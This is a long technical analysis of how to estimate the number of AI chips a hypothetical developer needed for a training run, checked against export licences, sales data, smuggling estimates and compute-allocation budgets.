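| Utilisation | 25% to 45% | 33.5% | 1.34 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 6% |

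The central values go into the usual formula:

3×10^25 ÷ (989×10^12 × 0.335 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 11,000 chips

The squared column adds up to 0.284, and the square root of that sum is 0.532. Since 10^0.532 is about 3.4, the 90% range runs from 11,000 ÷ 3.4 to 11,000 × 3.4, or about 3,200 to 38,000 H100s.

The declared 8,000 chips are well inside Developer A's range. To find the probability that the run needed more, the analyst first calculates the standard deviation. Half the width of the 90% range is 0.532 in base-10 logarithms, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard deviation is 0.532 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.32. The logarithm of 11,000 ÷ 8,000 is 0.14, which puts the declared count 0.43 standard deviations below the central estimate of 11,000. In a normal table, that corresponds to a probability of about two thirds that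 the run needed more than 8,000 chips.

The median is 11,000 chips, but the mean is about 14,600 because a few very high values pull it up, and the most likely value is only about 6,300. An analyst could defend any of the three as the best estimate. The most likely value is below 8,000 and the other two are above it, so reporting only one figure would hide the uncertainty.

### Which input to improve

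The variance shares show where more information would help. The table below shows how the range changes if an analyst learns that one input exactly equals its central value.

| What the analyst learns exactly | 90% range of H100s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,200 to 38,000 |
| Utilisation | 3,400 to 36,000 |
| Run length | 3,500 to 34,000 |
| Training compute | 6,400 to 19,000 |

Perfect utilisation data would hardly narrow the range. A reliable token count would narrow it far more and could also change the conclusion. If Developer A turned out to have used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the central estimate would fall to 7,300 chips, with a range of 4,200 to 12,500. The declared stock would then look barely sufficient.

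Even a good compute figure leaves a wide range of possible chip counts, because run length and utilisation are still uncertain. If Developer A declared its compute to within the 30% that the EU's guidelines ask for, the training run could still have needed anywhere from 5,600 to 20,000 chips.

Variance shares measure spread and don't reveal whether an input's central value is wrong. The main worry is utilisation, for which Epoch AI's database documentation gives a typical range of 30% to 50%. In its 2026 study of how two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent their computing budgets, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining because H800s have slower memory and links than H100s. If Developer A's chips were H800s and this lower range were right, the central requirement would rise to about 16,000 chips. DeepSeek's 33% on V3 is near the top of the lower range, so the range may be too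 low for a skilled team.

Only one of the two utilisation ranges is a 90% range. Epoch AI's range of 15% to 35% runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it is an 80% range. To convert it to a 90% range, an analyst multiplies the logarithm of the factor between the median and either end by 1.645 ÷ 1.282, which gives about 13% to 39%.

### Simulation

The table method works only if every input is roughly log-normal and independent of the others. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, has neither limit. For Developer A the steps are:

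1. Write down the formula for the chip count and choose a distribution for each input.
2. Draw one value of each input at random from its distribution.
3. Calculate the chip count from those values and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Epoch AI used 50,000 draws in its study of MiniMax and Z.ai.
5. Sort the results. With 50,000 draws, the 2,500th and 47,500th values mark the 90% range, and the 25,000th is the median.
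6. Count the share of results above the declared 8,000.
7. Hold one input at its central value and run the simulation again. The drop in variance is that input's share.

With three log-normal inputs, random sampling should reproduce the range of 3,200 to 38,000, which makes a good test of the code. With 50,000 draws, random noise would typically shift the two-thirds figure by only about 0.2 percentage points.

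The shape of a distribution often matters less than people expect. If every run length from 60 to 150 days were equally likely, the range would be about 3,100 to 35,000 chips. The shape matters more when an input has two distinct possible values. Suppose Developer A's 50 trillion tokens might be the size of its dataset, and analysts think the developer is equally likely to have gone through the data once or twice. No single log-normal curve describes this, but a simulation can use one pass in half its trials and two in the rest. The probability that the run needed more than 8,000 chips then rises from 67% to 79%.

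*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses log-normal distributions for most inputs and normal distributions for utilisation and the rate at which hardware loses value. A normal distribution for utilisation is reasonable if the range is narrow, but a wide one would produce some negative values.

### Inputs that move together

Developers choose the length of a run and the size of the cluster together, so the inputs aren't independent. A developer with a very large job will usually find more chips or train for longer. A simulation that draws compute and run length separately will sometimes pair a 9×10^25 FLOP job with a 60-day schedule, which few developers would attempt without an enormous cluster.

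An analyst can build the link into a simulation by giving run length a share of the random draw for compute. With z for a draw from the standard bell curve, and a correlation of 0.5:

z(time) = 0.5 × z(FLOP) + 0.87 × z(new)

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between training compute and run length narrows the range to about 4,100 to 30,000 chips and slightly raises the probability that the run needed more than 8,000, to 70%. The 0.5 is a guess. Training compute and run length have both grown over the years, which suggests a positive correlation, but that trend doesn't show how strong the correlation is among developers working at the same time.

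A developer that is short of chips can train for longer than its competitors. The range of 60 to 150 days describes normal practice, so it tends to exaggerate how many chips the companies under suspicion would need. Calculating how long the run would have taken on the declared 8,000 H100s is more informative. The central estimate is 131 days, with a 90% range of 42 to 408 days. There is a 42% chance that the run would have lasted more than 150 days, but only about a 16% chance that it would have exceeded 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing. The two-thirds figure therefore means that Developer A would probably have needed more than 8,000 chips to train on a normal schedule, not that its declaration is probably false.

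Errors can also be shared between models, which matters when an analyst adds up several runs. Epoch AI treats utilisation and the hourly price of a chip as conditions of the market, so each trial of its simulation draws a single utilisation and a single price and applies them to every model. If Developer A had published four similar models with independent errors in their token counts, some of the errors would cancel and the margin on the total compute would shrink from threefold to less than twofold. The margin would still be threefold if all four estimates relied on the same wrong reading of "tens of trillions".

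### Errors that a simulation can't catch

A simulation varies the numbers it is given, and it can't discover that the formula describes the wrong model or the wrong chip.

Analysts can catch a misread architecture by rebuilding the parameter count from the configuration file. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* does this for DeepSeek's V3, which has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each. Every expert consists of three grids of 2,048 × 7,168 weights:

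58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

V3 has 671 billion parameters, so about 17 billion lie outside these experts. Each token uses those plus 8 of the 256 experts, which hold about 20 billion. That makes about 37 billion active parameters, which matches DeepSeek's figure. If an analyst's reading of a configuration file doesn't reproduce the size of the published weights, the compute estimate is wrong too.

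Chips are harder to check, because developers often don't disclose which ones they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* is an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models, as of May 2026, on the company's site, the main one for sharing open models. Many leading American and Chinese developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) was the only notable lab the audit could link to Huawei's Ascend chips.

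An estimate can be wrong even when the chip is known, because versions of the same chip can differ in speed. In the MiniMax and Z.ai study, Epoch AI uses the H800 server version's 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, but for FP8 it uses the plug-in card's 1,513 trillion instead of the server version's 1,979 trillion. One model in the sample, MiniMax-M2, was trained in FP8. If MiniMax used the server version, the study overstates that model's chip-hours by about 31%, and the error is in all 50,000 draws.

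The weights may also derive from other models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that a publisher's name identifies who released a model, but not necessarily everything that went into it, such as another developer's base model or a merge of several models.

An analyst should work out a separate range for each of these possibilities. The table assumes that each leaves the other uncertainties unchanged.

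| Scenario | Central H100s or other chips | 90% range | Chance that the run needed more than 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 11,000 | 3,200 to 38,000 | 67% |
| Active parameters are really 50 billion | 5,500 | 1,600 to 19,000 | 31% |
| The H100s are plug-in cards | 14,400 | 4,200 to 49,000 | 79% |
| The chips are Ascend 950DTs | 32,000 | 9,500 to 110,000 | 97% |
| Developer A built on another company's model and added 14% more training | 1,500 | 450 to 5,300 | 1% |

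These rows differ on facts that somebody could check, and merging them into one wide range would hide that. A test of whether two models share an origin could rule out the last row, and an invoice could show which chips Developer A bought. An analyst who needs one probability before those facts are available has to weight each scenario. With a 10% chance that Developer A reused another company's model and a 90% chance that the main estimate is right, the probability falls from 67% to about 60%. The weights are judgements, so they should appear next to the result.

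### How published estimates have done

Few published compute estimates come with a full distribution. Epoch AI's database instead gives each model one of three grades, based on whichever of its compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. A model can keep the Confident grade even if its utilisation rate is assumed, because the plausible range of rates is narrow. Epoch AI uses different labels in a separate list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. That list labels GPT-4 "low-precision" at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, while the database grades it Speculative. The list names 33 models and mentions 22 more that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out.

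Cottier and colleagues express uncertainty as multiples of the central estimate. For models trained on graphics chips such as Nvidia's, their 90% range for the cost of hardware use and energy is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. They consider their chip-hour estimates accurate to within a factor of three, the same margin as for Developer A's training compute.

The table compares several estimates with figures that developers reported or analysts already knew. For each of the three models estimated from benchmark scores, Epoch AI left out the model's known compute, estimated it from the other models, and compared the estimate with the known figure.

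| Model | Method | Estimate | Reported or known figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, training added to V3 | Counting operations | 500,000 H800-hours | 147,000 H800-hours | 3.4 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Benchmark scores | 4.6×10^24 FLOP | 1.0×10^24 FLOP | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Benchmark scores | 1.5×10^25 FLOP | 7.9×10^24 FLOP | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | Benchmark scores | 2.6×10^25 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 1.5 times too low |
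| BLOOM-176B | Hardware and energy cost | $0.8 million | about $1.2 million | 1.5 times too low |
| OPT-175B | Hardware and energy cost | $0.7 million | $1.98 million | 2.8 times too low |

Across all its tests, the benchmark method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than a factor of 5 in 5% of cases. A fivefold margin on Developer A's compute estimate would widen its chip range to between 2,000 and 60,000. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute, as expected for a developer with unusually efficient methods.

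A benchmark estimate is still useful alongside a token count. Epoch AI similarly uses two estimates of smuggled chips, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on sales inside China, since every smuggled chip has to pass through both. If the token count and the benchmark scores both gave 3×10^25 FLOP for Developer A, and their errors were independent, the margin on compute would shrink from a factor of 3 to about 2.5, and the chip range would narrow to between 3,800 and 32,000. But Epoch AI doesn't apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, so it may not work for many recent releases.

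The two cost comparisons are weaker tests of a chip count because they also depend on prices. The BLOOM figure is an inference from the project's total budget and the final run's 37% share of the project's energy use. Both errors are within the range Cottier and colleagues gave.

The R1 estimate is the only one in the table published before the actual figure came out. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, at $2 per H800-hour. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many questions the model trained on at each step or how many answers it generated per question, so Epoch AI used 1,024 questions and 64 answers, taken from the company's earlier work. Epoch AI considered the number of questions the biggest source of uncertainty and thought its estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

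DeepSeek first disclosed the cost in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The first stage used 101,000 of those hours. Epoch AI had estimated that this stage took 6.1×10^23 FLOP, but the chips would have had to run at 84% of their FP8 peak to do that much work in the time, so the estimate must have been far too high. For a smaller model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way, the paper reports 512 answers per step, while Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 for R1.

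This comparison assumes DeepSeek's own figure is correct. The company reports using 512 chips for about 278 hours across the two main stages. An analyst who knew the 278 hours and trusted the outside estimate would have calculated about 1,800 chips, and might have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding about 1,300.

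## Counting the declared and licensed chips

Epoch AI overestimated the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, and an analyst can be just as wrong about the number of chips. Developer A's figure of 8,000 chips might come from export licences, the company's own statements, chip makers' sales, customs records or a model of the whole market, each of which measures something different.

### Licence records

The US government rarely publishes its export licence records. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to release the applications for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figures cover December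 2025 to May 2026, and the chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. BIS had begun to consider such applications case by case in January, under a policy change announced in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China, disclosure* (2026) reports that the documents mark the orders as "not shipped". Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May but none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, but gave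 no figure, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The number delivered by July was therefore above zero and far below 879,000. If an MI325X, like an H200, is worth about one H100-equivalent, counting approvals as deliveries would nearly triple the estimate of the computing power that China has legally bought from foreign makers. In 2021, when the committee published 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for suppliers of the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, BIS said that approved licences alone gave no meaningful insight into what the two companies had received, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

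A count of a company's licensed chips also has to include those licensed to its subsidiaries. Nvidia had approval to sell Tencent 75,000 chips, and AMD could sell a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary called Orient Power Holdings. A search for Tencent's name alone would find only about half of the roughly 150,000 chips. The 75,000 figure also appears for Alibaba, ByteDance and the ride-hailing company Didi, so it looks more like a limit on each sale than the number each buyer wanted.

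Licence records leave out nearly all the foreign chips that China has bought legally, because it bought them at times when the rules allowed their sale without a licence.

### Company and government statements

A company's statement can be more informative than a licence because it may describe chips that are installed and running, but the company chooses what to count. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes the 2,048 H800s used for that one model. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Those A100s are equivalent to about 3,150 H100s by ChinaTalk's conversion. The two sets of chips total about 5,200 H100-equivalents, but the figures are more than two years apart and neither is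 presented as a full inventory.

Most developers disclose less than DeepSeek, and Hugging Face's audit found that information about training hardware was sparse. Some of the best-known figures are disputed, such as Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips and the 16,000 Huawei chips in the leaked DeepSeek remarks, both of which Cunningham examines.

Governments also publish totals. China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, according to official conference data cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). One EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s, so this equaled about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS, or 1.05 million H100s, by the end of that year. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the end-of-year total at 1,590 EFLOPS, about 50% more. The comment doesn't give the number format, which could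 explain some of the difference. None of these totals can show how many chips Developer A had.

### Chip makers' sales

Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and have to report their revenue, so analysts can estimate how many chips they sold by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, and ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s, which implies about $12,000 each. If the true price were 10% lower, the same revenue would mean 11% more chips.

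Epoch AI maintains a dataset of sales by the major chip designers, which You, Somala and Edelman, in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe. It also uses company disclosures, analysts' reports and press coverage, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. ChinaTalk draws heavily on Epoch AI's data for its own count of chips sold in China:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
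|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nine other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |

ChinaTalk is most confident in the figures for foreign chips, except for the A100. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all of them probably went there.

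The figures for Chinese chips depend more on the conversion to H100s. ChinaTalk rates a 910C at about 0.77 of an H100, based on its specifications. Cunningham's ratio for training is eight to ten 910Cs per Blackwell chip, which would make each 910C worth 0.25 to 0.32 of an H100. On that basis, the 650,000 910Cs would add 165,000 to 205,000 H100s to China's training capacity instead of 499,000.

Sales figures record a chip's first buyer, who may resell it. US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that was sending them on to China. Nvidia would have recorded the chips inside them as ordinary sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Huawei ahead of Nvidia as a supplier to China by rated speed, as does the table, which lists 701,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 441,000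 for Nvidia. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips, most of them presumably Nvidia's, would put Nvidia ahead.

### Customs records

Customs data can show where goods went after the first sale, but customs categories are broad. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related products has about 100 product lines, from raw silicon to servers, and includes many goods that aren't for AI, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A record of imported servers may not show which chips they contained.

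Comparing two countries' records of the same trade is more useful. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The records can differ because a smuggler has to hide the destination from the exporting country, while the buyer in China has less to hide, since China doesn't ban the sale of chips under American controls. At the average price in Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents.

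The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, because if servers travel through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Prosecutors or journalists may also have already counted some of the missing servers in other cases, so an analyst can't simply add them to another smuggling estimate.

Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but of far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian mismatch. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It says its findings almost certainly understate the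 trade, since it counted only chips that were named in the documents.

Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI compute. It finds that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

### ChinaTalk's total for China

ChinaTalk's supply-side count combines several of these sources and fills the gaps with simulations. It adds up four groups of chips:

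| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Makers' sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | CNAS estimate for 2024, simulation for 2025 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Makers' sales |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centres |
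| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies need, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk claims only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. As with Developer A's inputs, this overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, in which case the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range is still defensible because some errors could affect several rows at once. For example, ChinaTalk takes many of its sales figures and its method of converting chips from Epoch AI.

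Leaving out the chips abroad, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were in China. That is about 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world, close to the 10% from customs data. The agreement is reassuring, but Epoch AI's data went into both estimates, so they are not independent.

ChinaTalk's total leaves out the H200s and MI325Xs that were awaiting approval when it made the estimate, and it doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out.

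### Smuggled chips

The best-known estimate for a single year comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The central figure is 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sold. The range is very wide because both inputs are guesses based on press investigations.

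ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025, with a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment became public, so the indictment raised the estimate by 30%. ChinaTalk also counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100. About a third of them were older A100s, so Epoch AI's version of the CNAS figures gives about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

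Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same trade from both ends. The diversion estimate starts with chips that have reportedly gone missing from legal supply chains:

1. Epoch AI lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists have reported, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for half of the H100-equivalents.
2. It reduces this for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China.
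3. It scales the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about 25% of it.

The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects this estimate most. Without the reductions in the second step, a rate of 80% would give about 350,000 and a rate of 10% would give 2.8 million. Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on research on tax evasion, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

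The second step is also hard to get right. The Supermicro indictment specifically claims that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half did. In another large case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, and its model allows for the chance that none of them went to China. An inspector would want to make this kind of comparison for Developer A, but in Megaspeed's case it didn't settle where the chips were, even with an inventory.

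The resale estimate follows CNAS's method but allows for more sellers in 2025 and larger volumes while the H20 was banned. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and scales up for the rest, which gives 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It then averages this with the diversion estimate, giving diversion more weight, and gets a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million through the end of 2025. Averaging narrows the range, possibly too much, because some of the same cases appear in both estimates and could make their errors correlated.

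At least one press report has credited Epoch AI with an estimate of two million smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's published median is 466,000 physical chips, with an upper end of about 1.1 million. The reporter may have confused smuggled chips with all of China's compute. Epoch AI says its 660,000 figure for smuggled compute would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million.

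SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has published a much higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. The figure excludes the H20 and H800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs could be*. SemiAnalysis doesn't give a number of chips, so Tom's Hardware divided the power by each chip's rating:

1.5×10^9 watts ÷ 700 watts ≈ 2.14 million H200s

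1.5×10^9 watts ÷ 1,000 watts = 1.5 million B200s

The headline's "up to 1.5 million" is therefore the lower of the two results. The B200s would also have more computing power. ChinaTalk rates each at about 2.5 H100s (2.3 by Nvidia's server specifications), so 1.5 million would equal about 3.8 million H100s.

Both results assume that the 1.5 gigawatts went to the chips alone. If the figure includes the rest of the data centre, there would be fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would give 1.5 million, just inside Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis may also include chips smuggled in 2026, which Epoch AI does not. Until SemiAnalysis publishes its conversion, the 1.5 gigawatts could represent anything from 1.5 million to 3.8 million H100-equivalents.

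### From a country to a developer

National totals of smuggled chips are weak evidence about any one developer. Developer A's shortfall of 3,100 chips on a 90-day run is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a seller who described a single order of 2,000 chips and a broker who arranged a $120 million sale of about 2,400. Two such orders would cover the shortfall. Almost any Chinese developer with enough money could have bought that many chips, but that isn't evidence that Developer A did.

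Analysts have tried to trace chips to individual companies, with better results in the United States than in China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. (The 20.2 million is very close to Epoch AI's global total in H100-equivalents, so these may not be counts of physical chips.)

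Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always help either, because most leading developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Developer A could have no chips in such a dataset and still have trained its model legally on rented ones.

### Adjusting the count

The first step in getting from chips received to chips available for training is to subtract those that arrived too late. None of the H200s licensed from December 2025 onward had reached China by May 2026, so they couldn't have been used to train a model finished that month, however many licences its developer held.

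The next step is to subtract chips that have broken or been resold. Some of China's A100s are now about six years old. If, for illustration, 5% of Developer A's chips failed for good each year, about 6,900 of 8,000 chips bought three years ago would still work. Resale is harder to track, because chips can be sold inside China without crossing a border or needing an American licence. Developer A might also have bought resold chips that the records list under another company's name.

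Domestic chips then have to be added. Suppose that 1,000 of Developer A's H100s arrived too late, another 400 had failed or been sold, and the company also owned 4,000 Ascend 910Cs:

| Step | H100s |
|---|---|
| Declared stock | 8,000 |
| Arrived after training ended | −1,000 |
| Failed or sold | −400 |
| 4,000 Ascend 910Cs, at Cunningham's training ratio | +1,000 to 1,300 |
| Available for training | 7,600 to 7,900 |

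The adjustments nearly cancel in this example. If the analyst had used ChinaTalk's rating for the 910C, the Huawei chips would have added about 3,100 H100s, for a total of 9,700. That difference is more than half the size of the original shortfall.

### What a real register would record

A register of chips would remove much of this guesswork. CNAS drafted legal text for a notification requirement covering AI chips, and proposals for international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals in July 2026 and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chips from production.

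In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, countries would declare their existing chips when they joined the agreement. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and any factory that monitors couldn't track would have to stop production. Like Shavit's directory of chip owners, the scheme relies on having few companies to watch. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

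To check Developer A's model, such a register would need to list each chip's exact model, its owner, its location and the dates it entered and left service. Those details would settle the questions about late deliveries, resale and domestic chips, but not what the chips had been used for.

The first declaration is the weak point, because a country could leave out chips it already had, and monitors would then have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become the hardest part of enforcement as the amount of hardware needed to break an agreement falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. The 3,100 H100s that Developer A appears to lack would draw about 2.2 megawatts, not counting cooling. If they were in China before the register began, satellites would probably not find them. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records,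 informants or a model too large to have been trained on the declared chips.

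## Allowing for inference, experiments and idle time

Even an exact count of Developer A's chips would overstate how many it could use for the final training run, because developers also use their chips to serve users, run experiments and train other models. If only 40% of the 8,000 H100s were free, the run's 1.0 million chip-days of work would have taken about 313 days on 3,200 chips, instead of 125 days on all 8,000. That is longer than 8.6 months (about 260 days), Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing.

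### The fleet budget

An analyst can write the work of the whole stock as a budget in chip-days:

chips × days = final run + serving + experiments + failed runs + synthetic data + reinforcement learning + idle time

If the number of chips changed, the left-hand side is the sum of the chips in service on each day. Serving is inference for users. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before the developer commits to it. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning have their own terms because the estimate of the final run does not include them.

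Idle time covers chips that have no job, for example because the developer has only just installed them or is keeping them in reserve for busy hours. It doesn't include the time chips spend waiting for data in the middle of a job, because the 35% utilisation already allows for those pauses.

The run's share of the chips depends on the period measured. Over a year, 8,000 chips provide 2.92 million chip-days, and Developer A's run would take 34% of them. During the run itself the share could be much higher, since many experiments come before a final run and most reinforcement learning comes after it. The table gives the share of the 8,000 chips that would be needed for different run lengths.

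| Length of the run | Share of the declared chips needed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 139% |
| 125 days | 100% |
| 150 days | 84% |
| 8.6 months | 48% |
| 313 days | 40% |
| 365 days | 34% |

### How developers divide their compute

The most detailed public breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported a $1 billion expense for research, spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI took this to mean that it had spent $2 billion on research in 2024. Training and research, which together make up research and development (R&D), therefore took about three quarters of the total. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, so these bills cover almost all of its compute, though they presumably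 leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, roughly 10% of the R&D spending and 7% of total compute spending.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared a year of that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models each company released over a year that began one quarter later. Final runs made up 22.6% of the R&D total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model whose training compute is very uncertain. Without that model family, the share is about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%. Z.ai's total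 covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so the true share of its final runs may be lower.

Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is the better measure for a budget in chip-days, because a rented chip costs the same per hour however efficiently it is used, and the developer can't use it for anything else in that hour.

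If Developer A made one final run a year and divided its R&D compute as MiniMax did, it would need about 12,000 H100s for R&D alone. Z.ai's share gives about 22,000 and OpenAI's about 29,000. But these figures reflect three companies' choices, and a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier may learn from its rivals which ideas work and spend more of its compute on final runs. That is consistent with MiniMax's split but not Z.ai's.

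The share of compute used to serve users varies a lot between companies and years. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, compared with 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free access took up to another 7% in 2026, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

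*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives a finer breakdown with less evidence behind it. Dean projected that in 2026 a leading American company would use 40% of its chips for training runs, 20% for synthetic data, 6% for experiments and 28% for serving outside users, with small shares for automated research and monitoring. He called this part of his forecast a best guess. He also projected 30% for outside users in 2025, assuming OpenAI was the leader, but Epoch AI's later estimate of about half suggests that this was too low.

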